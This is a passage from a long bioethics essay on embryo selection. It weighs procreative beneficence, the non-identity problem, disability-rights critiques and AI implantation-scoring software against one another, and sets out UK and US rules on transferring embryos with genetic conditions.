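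*The moral obligation to create children with the best chance of the best life* (Savulescu and Kahane, 2009) restates the principle more carefully. Couples who have decided to have a child, and who are able to select, have "a significant moral reason" to choose the one likely to enjoy the most well-being, though other reasons can outweigh it. The principle doesn't require anyone to start IVF in order to select, and it doesn't address whether to have children at all. Savulescu and Kahane also argue that it is better than a principle that leaves everything to the parents' preferences. On their view, a couple can make a bad choice that is within their rights.

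Seventeen of the 54 articles that Cohn and colleagues reviewed discuss Savulescu's principle of procreative beneficence. Teo (2025), in *From Abstinence to Assistance*, finds support for the principle in antinatalism, the view that it is wrong to have children because of the harms that existence brings. Teo does not defend antinatalism, but argues that people who find it compelling but still have children gain a further reason to follow the principle.

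### Embryo A and embryo B

If parents ignore Savulescu's advice and transfer the embryo predisposed to asthma, it is hard to say whom they have harmed, because that child would not otherwise have been born. Afnan and colleagues, including Savulescu, illustrate the difficulty with two embryos. Embryo A is more likely to implant than embryo B but also, unknown to anyone, more likely to develop cancer later in life. The software ranks A first, and A is born and gets cancer at 30.

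Choosing A because of the ranking didn't make A worse off, unless the cancer made A's life so bad that it was not worth living. If the clinic had transferred B instead, A would have stayed in the freezer and never been born, and any child born would have been B, a different person.

Philosophers call this the non-identity problem. An early statement of it is Parfit (1976), *On Doing the Best for Our Children*, which considers a woman who could have a child now or wait. People may say that her child would be better off if she waited. Parfit accepted this only in the sense that children are taller now than they were a hundred years ago, which does not mean that any particular child has grown.

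The problem arises only for choices that affect who exists. If the clinic had put embryo A in a fluid that raised its risk of cancer, it would have harmed A, because A would otherwise have lived without the extra risk. Afnan and colleagues note that this reasoning permits clinics to take greater risks when they select embryos than when they intervene on a particular one.

Some philosophers think an act can be wrong only if it makes a particular person worse off. If they are right, a clinic that ranks A first doesn't wrong the child, and it could keep ranking by chance of implantation alone even after learning about the cancer. It might still wrong the parents if it knew of the risk and didn't tell them.

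This view also has an awkward consequence for testing that almost everyone considers helpful. *Subsidizing PGD* describes a couple who both carry the mutation for spinal muscular atrophy, which normally kills in the first two years of life. They test their embryos and have a healthy child, Del. The testing has not benefited Del, because Del would not exist without it.

Others think a better outcome matters regardless of who exists to enjoy it. Parfit proposed such a principle in *Reasons and Persons* (1984): if the same number of people would live either way, it is worse if those who live have worse lives than the others would have had. Savulescu's principle depends on similar reasoning. It gives parents a reason to choose B because B's life would be better, not for B's sake, since B loses nothing by never existing. *Drugs, genes and screens* treats this as equivalent to saying that testing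 benefits the couple's "next child", whoever that turns out to be.

Parfit's principle settles less in the clinic than it seems to, because it compares outcomes with equal numbers of people, and A is more likely than B to produce a child. If a couple have only one transfer left, choosing B makes it more likely that nobody is born. The comparison then depends on whether it is good in itself for another happy person to exist, which philosophers still disagree about after decades of argument. If the couple intend to continue until they have one child, the number of children is likely to be about the same either way, and they can weigh the lower risk of cancer for a child from B against the greater chance of failed transfers.

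### Whether anyone can tell which life is best

In *The best possible child* (2007), the Oxford bioethicist Michael Parker rejects the duty Savulescu proposes, though he agrees that parents have important obligations concerning the lives their children can be expected to lead. One of his objections is that a good life is too complex for anyone to rank possible lives from better to worse.

Savulescu replied that parents need only judge in advance whether one feature, such as a tendency to asthma, is better to have or to lack. They don't need to rank whole lives or claim to know how a life will turn out. This answers Parker's objection when two embryos differ in one known respect, but sibling embryos differ in a great many, and somebody has to decide how much each difference matters.

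Sparrow (2007), in *Procreative Beneficence, Obligation, and Eugenics*, shows that the genes parents should choose depend heavily on their theory of a good life. If a good life is a pleasant one, they should look for the genes that produce the most serotonin, a chemical linked to mood. If a good life means getting what you want, they should avoid genes for ambition and curiosity, because easily pleased children are satisfied more often. Few parents would accept either conclusion. A more plausible theory lists things that are good for everyone, whether they want them or not, but people disagree about what belongs on the list. Savulescu thinks that the main theories all favour much the same familiar traits. Sparrow's examples suggest that this agreement disappears when parents try to maximise what a theory values.

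Companies that sell polygenic tests have had to decide, at least implicitly, what makes one embryo's prospects better than another's. *Embryo Screening for Polygenic Disease Risk* (Tellier, Eccles and colleagues, 2021), written partly by people who worked for the testing company Genomic Prediction, describes an "Embryo Health Score" that ranks a patient's embryos. Roughly, the score multiplies the predicted risk of each disease by its effect on lifespan and adds up the results. An embryo with a 10% risk of a disease that shortens life by ten years would lose one point. An embryo with a 40% risk of a disease that shortens life by two years would lose 0.8 points and rank higher. Someone who cares more about years of illness than about length of life might reverse the order.

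Tellier and colleagues report that choosing embryos by a score covering eleven conditions, including breast cancer, diabetes and heart attack, lowers the risk of all of them at once. This answers the worry that avoiding one disease will bring on another. But the score gives no weight to friendship, talent or anything else outside medicine. Cohn and colleagues quote a warning that selecting against bipolar disorder might also select against creativity. How much creativity to give up to prevent a case of bipolar disorder is the kind of question that Parker thinks has no clear answer.

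### Whether a duty can exist if nobody is wronged

Rebecca Bennett, a bioethicist at the University of Manchester, raised a different objection to the principle in "The Fallacy of the Principle of Procreative Beneficence" (2009). A child born with asthma, or with a disability compatible with a good life, is no worse off than if its parents had chosen differently, because it would otherwise not have existed. She doubted that a choice that harms nobody can be morally wrong. She argued that most people would prefer a child without such a condition, and that Savulescu had mistaken this preference for a duty.

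Parfit had already tested this idea by imagining two medical programmes. In one, doctors treat pregnant women for an illness that would otherwise disable the child. In the other, they find women with a temporary condition and advise them to wait two months before conceiving. Each programme reduces the number of disabled births by the same amount. Cancelling the treatment would leave particular children worse off, but cancelling the advice would not, because the women would have conceived different children if they had waited. Parfit thought the programmes were equally worth funding.

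Readers who agree with Parfit have to accept that an outcome can be worse even if it is worse for nobody. Bennett's supporters can say that Parfit's example is about public spending, and that a reason for a health service to fund a programme does not by itself create a duty for a couple. The example supports the claim that parents have some reason to choose the healthier embryo more strongly than the claim that they do wrong if they don't.

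Sparrow thinks that Savulescu conflates having a reason to choose a feature with having an obligation to choose it. Parents trivially have a reason to choose a feature they believe will help their child, but an obligation would apply whatever they wanted. Sparrow doubts that parents are obliged to get the best even for a child who has been born and can be harmed. Such an obligation would require them to spend all their spare money on education and teach their children English, Mandarin, Hindi and Spanish. Nobody criticises parents for doing less, or for having a baby before they can offer it perfect conditions.

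Choosing between embryos that already exist demands much less of parents than teaching a child four languages. If the couple in Savulescu's example already have the test results, choosing the embryo with the lower asthma risk adds no extra burden, and it seems odd to refuse. The 2009 version fits that case well, because it gives parents a "significant moral reason" that other considerations can outweigh. That reason weakens as the drawbacks grow, for example if the embryo with better prospects is less likely to implant, or if a woman would need another egg collection to find such an embryo.

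### Children as gifts

Sandel objects that parents should receive children as gifts and not as projects. His objection is about attitude, so it doesn't depend on harm to the child. He feared that parents who select traits will lose what the theologian William May called "openness to the unbidden", the ability to welcome what one did not choose. Several articles reviewed by Cohn and colleagues express a related fear, that children will feel that their parents' love depends on meeting expectations. These fears are predictions, because the children selected by polygenic score are still very young.

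Defenders of selection reply that parents already do much to influence how their children turn out, from taking folic acid before conception to paying for music lessons, and most still love the children they get. Sandel did not object to treating or preventing illness, so his objection applies less to the asthma example than to choosing for intelligence. It barely applies to an implantation score, which gives a couple no information about their child's character or abilities.

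### The comparison with eugenics

In the early twentieth century, governments in the United States, Germany, Sweden and elsewhere sterilised people whom officials considered unfit to have children. Savulescu's defenders point out that, unlike the eugenicists, he opposes coercion and is concerned with the good of the child rather than the quality of the population. *From Public Eugenics to Private Eugenics* describes a similar division between "private" selection by parents, which some scholars accept, and "public" selection for the benefit of the state.

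Sparrow accepts that someone can believe in a duty without wanting the law to enforce it, but he thinks a real duty would still have consequences that Savulescu underplays. Parents who failed to choose the best child would be doing wrong, and other people would often have reason to tell them so. Since there can be only one best child, or a few equally good ones, everyone who did their duty would aim for the same kind of child. In a racist or homophobic society, parents would have a reason to select the children whom prejudice favours, because those children could expect easier lives. A defender can reply that the reason not to cooperate with prejudice is stronger. The 2009 version of the principle allows that reply, but is a less definite guide as a result.

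The pressure Sparrow describes can come from sellers as well as governments. Fechtel (2026), in *Is Your Embryo Harvard Material?*, describes advertisements that the testing company Nucleus Genomics placed in the New York subway in autumn 2025, with slogans such as "Have your best baby" and "Have a smarter baby". He argues that such services leave future parents wondering whether they are doing everything they should. Tellier and colleagues wrote that it would be "unconscionable" to deny polygenic screening to families with a history of breast cancer who lack the BRCA mutations. In an American survey cited by Cohn and colleagues, more than 90% of respondents expressed concern that polygenic screening would encourage eugenic thinking. All of this weakens the assurance that selection stays a free choice as long as the state keeps out of it, though none of it amounts to forced sterilisation.

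### What a best-life duty implies for an implantation score

Even if Savulescu is right, it doesn't follow that clinics should rank embryos with a tool such as iDAScore. His principle concerns how well the child's life will go, while iDAScore estimates the chance of a heartbeat at seven weeks. If two embryos score 8.7 and 7.9 and the couple know nothing else about them, they have no reason to expect either to have the better life, so the principle leaves them free to choose. Their reason to transfer the first is that the transfer is less likely to fail. This is the simplest defence of ranking, and it doesn't depend on a duty to choose the best child.

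When something is known about later health, the principle can count against the ranking. Suppose embryo A has a 45% chance of birth and a 12% lifetime risk of a serious cancer, while B has a 40% chance of birth and a 4% risk. Implantation software puts A first. A couple who follow Savulescu have a reason to start with B, and must decide whether lowering their child's cancer risk by eight points is worth a five-point lower chance of birth on the first transfer. Patients may well decide that it isn't. In the Belgian study, various participants said people generally care more about which embryo will lead to a pregnancy than which is healthiest.

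Nobody knows how often choosing the embryo most likely to implant conflicts with choosing the child with the best prospects. Afnan and colleagues suggest that a trait harmful in later life might go with a higher chance of implantation, and that embryologists may already be selecting for such a trait by eye without knowing it. They want trials to follow the children for decades as well as count births. Savulescu put his name to a warning against opaque embryo scores twenty years after arguing that parents should select the best child. The two positions are consistent, because parents who want to choose the child with the best prospects need to know what they are selecting for, and they cannot learn that from an unexplained score.

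## The disability objection

Savulescu's couple pass over the embryo with a predisposition to asthma because they expect the other embryo's life to go better. Some disabled people reason that if parents, doctors and health services all work to prevent births like theirs, others must think it would have been better if they had not been born either. Philosophers call this the expressivist objection because it concerns what selection expresses about people who are already alive. It does not depend on embryos having any moral status.

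Disability activists and scholars first raised the objection against prenatal testing followed by abortion, then extended it to genetic testing of IVF embryos. Software that scores embryos from images came later, and the objection does not apply to it in the same way.

### The critique from Asch, Parens and Saxton

Adrienne Asch, an American bioethicist who was blind, wrote the best-known version of the disability objection with Erik Parens of the Hastings Center, a bioethics institute in New York State. Their report, *Disability Rights Critique of Prenatal Genetic Testing* (1999), came out of a two-year project. Asch later recalled that the project's members disagreed most about how bad it is to have a disability. Marsha Saxton, a disability scholar born with spina bifida, trained as a genetic counsellor and came to the subject through both the women's health and disability movements.

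Saxton (2010), in *Perspectives on Disability Rights, Prenatal Testing and Abortion*, calls the message sent by selection "the greatest insult" to disabled people, because selection implies that some of them have DNA so flawed that they did not deserve to be born. She feared that embryo testing in IVF would lead to "admission standards" for every fetus. The philosopher Susan Wendell, quoted in *Hostile environments?*, expresses the message as "we do not want any more like you".

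Asch and Parens also object that selection lets one trait stand for a whole person. Magnusson (2025), in *Disability, Relational Equality, and the Expressivist Objection*, recounts Asch's comparison with a professor who dismisses a student because of her looks, as if they settled what she could contribute in class. Similarly, parents who learn that an embryo would become a child with Down syndrome may consider nothing else, although they can learn little from the diagnosis about what living with that child would be like. Wasserman and Asch (2006), in *The Uncertain Rationale for Prenatal Disability Screening*, argue that parents should instead aspire to "unconditional welcome". If a child they already have develops diabetes, loving parents make room for it in family life, and Wasserman and Asch see no reason to refuse the same challenge in advance.

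The charge that selection treats one trait as the most important thing about a person fits abortion better than it fits IVF. A woman who ends a wanted pregnancy after a test turns away the one child she was expecting. A couple with four blastocysts will pass over three of them for now in any case. They may choose by a single trait because they know almost nothing else about the embryos, not because they think that trait matters most. Wasserman and Asch could still ask why the trait should count against an embryo at all.

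The critics' other worry is that people with a condition will lose support as fewer of them are born. Asch (2003), in *Disability Equality and Prenatal Testing*, cites the legal writers Lori Andrews and Michelle Hibbert, who speculate that people may feel less obliged to help those with genetic disease once they stop seeing it as a matter of chance. Money spent on tests also can't be spent on treatment. Wasserman and Asch point to a study of early screening for Down syndrome that reportedly cost an American government institute $15 million. They suggest that such funds might be better spent on research into the health and abilities of children with genetic conditions.

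The objection rests on Asch's view that most of the disadvantage of disability comes from badly designed buildings, schools and workplaces, and from prejudice, rather than from the impairment itself. A test that prevents the birth of a wheelchair user does not make any building more accessible.

Asch and Saxton both defend abortion rights and do not want to restrict women's choices. Saxton says she does not think a woman who has aborted a disabled fetus wishes that Saxton had never been born. Asch criticizes the professionals who promote testing and give one-sided information. She cites a 1992 comparison by Abby Lippman and Benjamin Wilfond of how counsellors described Down syndrome and cystic fibrosis. Families who already had an affected child heard about school, play and friendships, while prospective parents heard mainly about medical complications. *Genetic Testing and the Rush to Perfection*,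 a 2019 report from the National Council on Disability, a US federal advisory body, adds that counsellors are required to learn little about disabled people's lives and increasingly work for the companies that sell the tests.

### How disabled people rate their own lives

Several studies suggest that outsiders underestimate how good life with a disability can be. In 1999 the sociologist Gary Albrecht and the anthropologist Patrick Devlieger reported on interviews with 153 disabled people. Of those with moderate to serious disabilities, 54.3% described their quality of life as good or excellent. Albrecht and Devlieger called this the disability paradox, because most observers would have expected much worse.

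Some other studies found a wider gap. In 1994 Kenneth Gerhart and colleagues asked American emergency staff to imagine having a severe spinal cord injury. Only 18% thought they would be glad to be alive, compared with 92% of people who had such an injury. In 2021 Lisa Iezzoni and colleagues reported that 82.4% of 714 American doctors believed that people with significant disability have a worse quality of life than other people. In 2011 Brian Skotko and colleagues reported that nearly 99% of the 284 people with Down syndrome they surveyed, all aged 12 and over, said they were happy with their lives.

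Some of these figures probably overstate how well people with disabilities fare. Skotko's team found its participants through Down syndrome organisations, whose members may get more help than most, and its results leave out people too disabled to answer a survey. In Albrecht and Devlieger's study, almost half of those with moderate to serious disabilities did not call their lives good. People also adapt, so someone who sincerely reports a happy life might still have been happier without the condition.

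Asch rejects the idea that people born with a disability are content because they don't know what they are missing. She writes that others tell them all their lives what they are missing, often in tones of pity. She could not see a baby's smile and was sure she would have enjoyed it, but she considered losing an ability a misfortune, unlike never having had it. Magnusson describes a related distinction that the philosopher Elizabeth Barnes makes between being worse off in one respect and being worse off overall. A deaf person is worse off when it comes to music, but sign language and a deaf community may add enough that life as a whole is no worse.

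The surveys refute the belief that most disabled people have miserable lives, and many parents and doctors seem to hold something close to that belief when they make decisions. The surveys don't refute Savulescu's weaker claim that a condition can make a child's life somewhat less good than another child's would have been. They also don't apply to conditions such as Tay-Sachs disease, whose most common form kills in early childhood. Asch excludes conditions that are lethal in the first months or years of life from her critique.

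### Whether a choice carries a message

Allen Buchanan, an American philosopher and one of the earliest critics of the objection, proposed that a decision expresses a judgment only if nobody could be moved to make the decision, or could rationally make it, without believing the judgment. Choosing an embryo without a disability fails this test, because a couple may worry about the strain on their marriage, or about a sibling who already needs a great deal of care, and still regard disabled people as their equals. Bonnie Steinbock, who defends selection, concludes that wanting to avoid having a disabled child does not show that a couple values disabled people less.

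Magnusson objects that this reply shows only that a harmless motive is possible, not that people have it. A man might miss his uncle's birthday party because he was delayed at work, but if he stayed away because he can't stand his uncle, his absence expresses dislike. Harmless-sounding motives can also rest on false assumptions, for example that a disabled child will bring the family little joy.

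The meaning of an act also doesn't depend only on what the person intended. The bioethicist Søren Holm gives the example of an artist who burns another country's flag to make a point about nationalism. The people of that country can reasonably take offence whatever the artist meant. Given the history of forced sterilisation and worse, disabled people may have similar grounds for seeing contempt in embryo selection.

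Most disabled people never learn what a particular couple did with their embryos, however, but they can easily learn what a government funds or a company advertises. Asch did not think that parents' decisions should count as messages to outsiders. She and Magnusson object mainly to what institutions do, and institutions have fewer private reasons to appeal to. A health service that justifies testing by the cost of caring for disabled people publicly presents that cost as one to avoid. *Prenatal Screening, Reproductive Choice, and Public Health* discusses the reply that a screening programme largely avoids the objection if it measures its success by informed decisions rather than prevented births. This would be a real improvement, but the programme would still have to choose which conditions to test for.

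Some bioethicists want to allow tests for serious conditions and forbid them for trivial ones, to prevent "designer babies". Asch thought this distinction insulted disabled people most clearly, because by making an official list of serious conditions, society would tell everyone who has one that parents should consider avoiding people like them. She preferred to let parents test for anything, so that a test for tone deafness would be as acceptable as one for deafness. This follows from her view that selection is wrong because it singles out disability, but many people who share her dislike of selection will find it hard to accept, because it would give companies such as Nucleus the freedom they want.

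### The condition and the person

Buchanan's other reply is that people can want fewer disabilities in the world because they care about the people who have them. Oncologists try to get rid of cancer, and nobody thinks they despise cancer patients. *Three models for the regulation of polygenic scores in reproduction* makes the same point with folic acid. Women take it in pregnancy to prevent spina bifida and similar conditions, and doing so doesn't insult people who have spina bifida.

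The comparison between folic acid and embryo selection fails in one respect, as *Three models for the regulation of polygenic scores in reproduction* partly concedes. Folic acid protects a child who will be born anyway, whereas embryo selection prevents a condition only by causing a different child to be born, the same fact that makes the non-identity problem hard. Wasserman and Asch therefore deny that selection is preventive medicine in the ordinary sense. Saxton might welcome folic acid and still object to a test that would have screened her out.

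Some people also regard their disability as part of who they are. Many members of the Deaf community see themselves as a cultural minority with its own language. Magnusson describes Martha's Vineyard, an island off Massachusetts where, in the late nineteenth century, one baby in 155 was born deaf. Hearing residents commonly knew sign language, and deafness carried little stigma. It would sound odd to tell such a community that one values its members but would like there to be no more deaf people. Buchanan and his co-authors answer that few disabilities have a culture of this kind, and that Tay-Sachs disease, for example, does not.

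The distinction between the condition and the person is therefore most convincing for conditions that would do serious harm in any society, and much weaker for those whose harm comes mostly from how other people behave.

### Support alongside selection

Steinbock points out that American law became much more generous to disabled people in the decades when prenatal testing spread. In 1990, Congress passed the Americans with Disabilities Act, which bans discrimination in employment and public services. Asch answered that the progress was partly an illusion. In 2003, she noted that disabled Americans still had less education, work and political influence than others, and that courts often ruled against them when they sued employers.

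Neither argument shows how testing affects support for disabled people. Disability rights might have grown faster without testing, and disabled people's low employment might have had nothing to do with it. To show the effect that Andrews and Hibbert feared, researchers would have to compare support for people whose conditions became rarer through testing with support for people whose conditions did not.

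The fear that embryo selection in IVF will make disabled people rare seems exaggerated. ASRM counted more than 100,000 American IVF births in 2024, roughly 3% of all births in the country, and most disabilities result from accident, illness or age rather than from genes that a clinic could detect. But selection could make particular inherited conditions much rarer, because couples who know they carry a mutation sometimes choose IVF to test for it. The smaller group of patients may then find it harder to attract research money or specialist doctors.

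Daniel Wikler, one of Buchanan's co-authors, admitted to Asch that there is a tension between trying to prevent disabilities and insisting on the equal worth of disabled people. He thought it was possible to do both but not easy, partly because so many people with these conditions do just fine. He still favoured prevention in many cases but was willing to consider giving it up in some.

### Whether a demeaning message wrongs anyone

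Timothy Murphy, an American philosopher, argues that even if selection sends a hurtful message, this gives no reason to restrict parents, because disabled people remain as free as before to study, travel, form relationships and receive help. In 2022 the Court of Appeal in England reached a comparable conclusion in a case brought by Heidi Crowter, who has Down syndrome. She had challenged the law that allows abortion after 24 weeks when the fetus has a serious disability. The court accepted that the law offends many disabled people, and that they may take it to mean that their lives are worth less, but held that this perception alone did not interfere with their right to private life.

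Magnusson replies that a state can wrong its citizens by what it expresses, even if it does them no other harm. A law that gave black and white citizens separate but equally good public washrooms would still be an insult. He imagines a government that pays for embryo and fetal tests for achondroplasia, the most common cause of dwarfism. People with dwarfism can live full lives, and much of their disadvantage comes from stigma, so the government cannot easily say that it is protecting the children. Magnusson argues that people with dwarfism would have a legitimate complaint, whatever the officials intended.

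He weighs this complaint against the interests of parents, and thinks their interests outweigh it when a condition causes severe suffering in any society. A public testing programme for Tay-Sachs disease is therefore justified. The objection then applies only to particular conditions and programmes, which makes it less sweeping than Saxton's version, but it is easier to defend and can also be used to judge embryo-scoring software.

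### Selection that nobody intends

Afnan and colleagues think that AI could make the disability objection apply much more widely, because ranking embryos by implantation score could lead clinics to select against people with any trait that lowers the chance of implantation. If embryos with some genetic condition tend to form a cavity a few hours late, and late embryos implant less often, a model trained on past transfers will learn to give them lower scores. Clinics will then transfer them last, and many will stay frozen after the first baby is born. As a result, fewer people with the condition will be born, even though nobody in the clinic considered it.

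It is unknown how many disabilities this could affect. A trait can affect the score only if it shows in the pictures, and there is no obvious reason why a gene for deafness would change how a five-day embryo looks. Down syndrome is more likely to affect the score, because many embryos with the extra chromosome miscarry and the iDAScore studies found that scores partly reflect an embryo's chromosomes. The selection is also sometimes partly intended. The failures in iDAScore's training data included embryos that clinics had discarded for abnormal chromosomes, and some of these may have been embryos with Down syndrome that could have become babies. If so, the model learned from earlier decisions against disability as well as from failed pregnancies.

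Using an implantation score expresses nothing about disabled people by Buchanan's test, since a user needs no opinion of them to want a transfer that works. The same is true for now by Holm's test, because someone who hears that a couple transferred their highest-scoring embryo will infer that they wanted a baby. That inference would change if a developer learned that its model marked down embryos with a particular condition that did not otherwise prevent birth, and kept selling the model without telling anyone. Magnusson's account supports the same conclusion, since a government could justify paying for implantation scoring, if it works, by the failed transfers it spares patients, which has nothing to do with the worth of disabled lives.

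Afnan and colleagues recommend watching for such effects and making sure that everyone alive has the resources for a reasonable chance of a good life, but they don't conclude that clinics should give up selection. They also prefer models whose reasoning people can inspect, because developers could then see which features of an embryo lower its score and check whether those features are associated with a disability. Aufieri and Mastrocola list the same wider objection among the risks of AI selection.

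Monitoring would be difficult because the numbers at any one clinic are small. About one American baby in 700 has Down syndrome, so a clinic with 1,000 births a year would expect one or two and could not tell a fall from chance. Detecting a fall would take pooled records from many clinics, and even those might not be enough for rarer conditions. The advice about resources is a version of Steinbock's reply, so Asch's doubts about whether society will do its part apply to it too.

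### Models trained to detect aneuploidy

Unlike implantation scores, models that predict chromosome number from images are trained to find embryos with the wrong number. In *The new frontier in assisted reproduction*, Raz, Halsband and colleagues (2025) list reducing the risk of conditions such as Down syndrome among the benefits of AI screening. They suggest that people may find grading embryos for their potential to implant less controversial than selecting for traits, and they conclude that AI intensifies the old dispute about selection without fundamentally changing it. That seems right for chromosome models. With implantation scores, AI does change something, because clinics could select against a disability without anyone having decided to.

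A couple may use a chromosome model for the same reason they would use an implantation score, to improve their chance of having a baby. Most embryos with an abnormal number of chromosomes never become babies, and wanting to avoid a miscarriage implies no opinion about people with Down syndrome. But these models usually estimate only whether an embryo's chromosomes are normal, not which one is extra or missing. A low score could therefore reflect an extra chromosome 16, which almost always ends in miscarriage, or an extra chromosome 21, which can result in a child with Down syndrome who lives to 60.

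A couple who would gladly raise a child with Down syndrome but want to avoid another miscarriage can't act on those values using the software alone, because it doesn't identify the affected chromosome as a biopsy would. This problem is similar to Asch's complaint that a single trait stands in for the whole child, but here the parents don't even know the trait. Clinics could partly address this objection by telling patients, before any scoring, that embryos with low chromosome scores may include some that could become children with Down syndrome. If a clinic discards such embryos because of an image score without telling the parents, they never get to make the choice that Asch wanted professionals to inform.

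### Patients who want a child with a disability

A few patients want to select for a genetic condition rather than against it. In 2002 a deaf American couple, Sharon Duchesneau and Candy McCullough, attracted worldwide criticism for choosing a sperm donor from a family with five generations of deafness. They hoped for a deaf child who would share their language and community. In the only published survey on the question, from 2008, four American clinics said they offered embryo testing to select for a genetic condition.

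British law bars clinics from favouring embryos known to have a genetic abnormality that brings a significant risk of serious disability or illness. Under section 13(9) of the Human Fertilisation and Embryology Act 1990, which Parliament added in 2008, such embryos "must not be preferred" to embryos not known to have one. In notes published with the bill, the government gave the choice of deaf donors abroad as an example of what it wanted to prevent, and deaf campaigners protested. A clinic may transfer an affected embryo if no other is suitable.

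The rule ranks embryos by law. It does not mention the value of disabled people, and its supporters can say that it protects the child, but a deaf child has no other way to exist, so the rule can't spare that child anything. It also lets parents choose a hearing child over a deaf one but not the reverse. Supporters who think that deafness narrows a person's options will accept this difference. For Asch, who objected to any official list of conditions to avoid, it would be a clear case of the state taking sides. Savulescu believed that choosing deafness was a mistake, but argued in 2002 that couples like Duchesneau and McCullough should be free to make it.

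The United States has no specific law on transferring affected embryos and relies on doctors' judgment. ASRM's ethics committee offers guidance on single-gene conditions in its opinion *Transfer of embryos affected by monogenic conditions* (2025), which follows ASRM's *Transferring embryos with genetic anomalies detected in preimplantation testing* (2018). The committee says that patients seldom ask for such a transfer, and that when they do, it is nearly always because they have no unaffected embryos left.

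The committee strongly discourages doctors from transferring an embryo very likely to become a child with a life-threatening condition that is severe from early on and allows no possibility of reasonable function. If doctors can treat or manage the condition well, they may ethically agree to the transfer or refuse it, as long as they don't discriminate against the patient. The same holds when nobody knows what a genetic finding means. The committee advises clinics to write down their policy and show it to patients before treatment starts, so that no patient learns after the test that the clinic won't transfer the only embryos they have.

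One argument the committee notes for agreeing is that fertile people may conceive a child with a serious condition without anyone's permission, and infertile people should have the same freedom. It calls the idea that some offspring are unworthy of joining the human race "deeply repugnant", and considers the cost of disabled children to society a highly problematic reason for refusing. Yet it also uses the term "intentional diminishment" when parents seek a child with a condition. A Deaf couple would say that the term assumes deafness is a diminishment, which is the point in dispute.

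Image scores complicate both systems. Suppose a British couple have had their embryos tested, and the one with a serious genetic condition scores 8.7 for implantation while the unaffected one scores 5.2. Section 13(9) does not mention the reason for a preference, so the clinic apparently has to transfer the embryo scored 5.2 first if it is suitable, even though the couple care only about getting pregnant. Without the test, the clinic could have followed the software, because the rule covers only embryos known to be affected. Image models misjudge chromosomes too often for their output to count as knowledge of an abnormality, and a clinic that treated it that way would be refusing patients an embryo based on a guess.

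## Whether a score measures the chance of pregnancy or the worth of a life

An embryo with a serious genetic condition can score 8.7 for implantation because the software predicts only pregnancy, not the life that might follow. People who defend ranking rely heavily on this distinction. They compare the score to a forecast of rain and say that a clinic can act on it without judging what any embryo is worth. Critics answer that a clinic acting on the score gives one possible person a chance of life and withholds that chance from another.

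### Why a forecast is not a verdict

Suppose a clinic transfers an embryo with a score of 2.8 and a healthy girl is born. Her score was low because similar-looking embryos rarely implant. Nobody would conclude that she is worth less than her brother, who scored 8.7. A scan at seven weeks can show whether a forecast of pregnancy was right, but it can't confirm or refute a claim about someone's worth.

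The chance of pregnancy also depends on things outside the embryo. Maekawa, Kiritani and colleagues (2026), in *AI prediction models based on time-lapse imaging for good embryos*, describe software that uses a video of the embryo and the mother's age. Two embryos that developed identically on video could get different scores if one mother was 30 and the other 42. A mother's age is good evidence about the chance of pregnancy, but an absurd reason to think one embryo matters more. The researchers add that the condition of the uterus affects implantation, and their software had no information about it.

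All this seems enough to show that an implantation score doesn't measure worth. It doesn't show that choosing by the score is innocent.

### What acting on the forecast does

Julian Koplin, who led the Monash University study of embryo assessment, said in the university's *Ethical concerns over AI choosing which embryos may be born* that algorithms are "beginning to make decisions about who is brought into the world".

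A score is a reason to choose one embryo over another only if the clinic has an aim, which in IVF is usually a baby as soon as possible. Given that aim, the clinic has a reason to transfer the embryo scored 8.7 before the one scored 2.8. If the parents then have the family they wanted, nobody transfers the lower-scored embryo, and the person it might have become never exists, whatever the staff thought of its worth.

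Choosing one embryo over another needn't imply a judgment about the worth of either, just as choosing which of two patients gets an intensive care bed needn't. But intensive care staff try to save each patient for that patient's own sake, whereas a couple choose which embryo to transfer first because it is the most likely to give them the pregnancy they want. So a critic can accept that the score is only a forecast and still object that the clinic ranks embryos by their usefulness to somebody else.

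Choosing among embryos by score would be seriously wrong if embryos were persons, but it is not obviously wrong otherwise. Critics and defenders can therefore agree about what the score means and still disagree about the choice, because they disagree about the embryo's moral status.

### "Good quality" and "best embryo"

The words laboratories use to grade embryos make a forecast of pregnancy sound like a judgment of the embryo's worth. ASRM describes the standard grades as a language that professionals and patients can both understand, and some grading systems use the words "good," "fair" and "poor." Maekawa and colleagues use "good embryos" in their paper's title to mean embryos that can implant and have normal chromosomes. A patient who hears that she has one good embryo and two poor ones may not understand the words in that sense.

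The label "poor" also sounds more final than it is, because some low-graded embryos do become children. Palmer, Chavez-Badiola and colleagues (2025), in *Can artificial intelligence guided feedback improve embryologists' selection of euploid embryos*, explain that British embryologists usually treat blastocysts graded AA, AB, BA or BB as high-quality and consider them for transfer. Each clinic follows its own procedures in deciding whether to transfer, freeze or discard the others.

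Social scientists have studied how patients think about their embryos more than how they react to the grades. In 2005, Robert Nachtigall and colleagues published interviews with 58 couples who had used donor eggs and still had frozen embryos. Some thought of the embryos as tissue, others as an insurance policy, and others as "virtual" children or as siblings of the children they already had. A grade of "poor" is unlikely to trouble patients who think of an embryo as tissue much, but those who think of it as their child's sibling may hear something closer to a remark about a child.

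Grades can also change what happens to an embryo by changing what people call it. Mette Svendsen and Lene Koch, who did fieldwork in Denmark, argued in 2008 that fertility clinic staff make embryos "spare" by deciding which ones are good enough for treatment.

Patients seem to give great weight to the word "best". *Best quality vs. sex selection* covers ten years of choices by patients at a New Jersey centre who had at least one chromosomally normal embryo of each sex. Slightly more than half asked for the best-quality embryo, and 45.5% chose by sex. The figures don't show whether those who asked for the best quality wanted the highest chance of pregnancy or thought that a better-looking embryo would become a healthier child. The clinic's word "best" could mean either, but only the first meaning has much evidence behind it.

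Parents can go on misreading embryo scores after treatment ends. ASRM's *Use of preimplantation genetic testing for polygenic disorders (PGT-P)* (2026) warns that patients may feel torn about transferring "suboptimal" embryos and may go through further IVF cycles in search of better ones. Its ethics committee also fears that families will regard later-born siblings as less healthy if the parents transferred the lowest-risk embryo first. The committee was writing about DNA scores, which give some evidence, however slight, about a child's health. Parents could draw the same conclusion about siblings whose embryos scored 8.7 and 5.2 for implantation, although those scores are not meant to predict a child's health.

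Sometimes a clinic treats the forecast as a rule. Gènéthique's *DPI-A : « On leur avait dit que cela améliorerait leurs chances »* (2026) quotes a patient who had been through more than thirty IVF cycles in four countries. She said that a genetic test, rather than the couple or their doctors, had decided which embryos they could keep trying with. The test was a chromosome biopsy, which is much more reliable than an image score. Palmer and colleagues count three live births from 267 transfers of embryos with abnormal results, across four studies. A clinic can reasonably advise against a transfer with those odds. But if it refuses to let patients act against the forecast, they experience the forecast as a verdict. The same refusal would be much harder to defend for a score that puts one pair of embryos in three in the wrong order.

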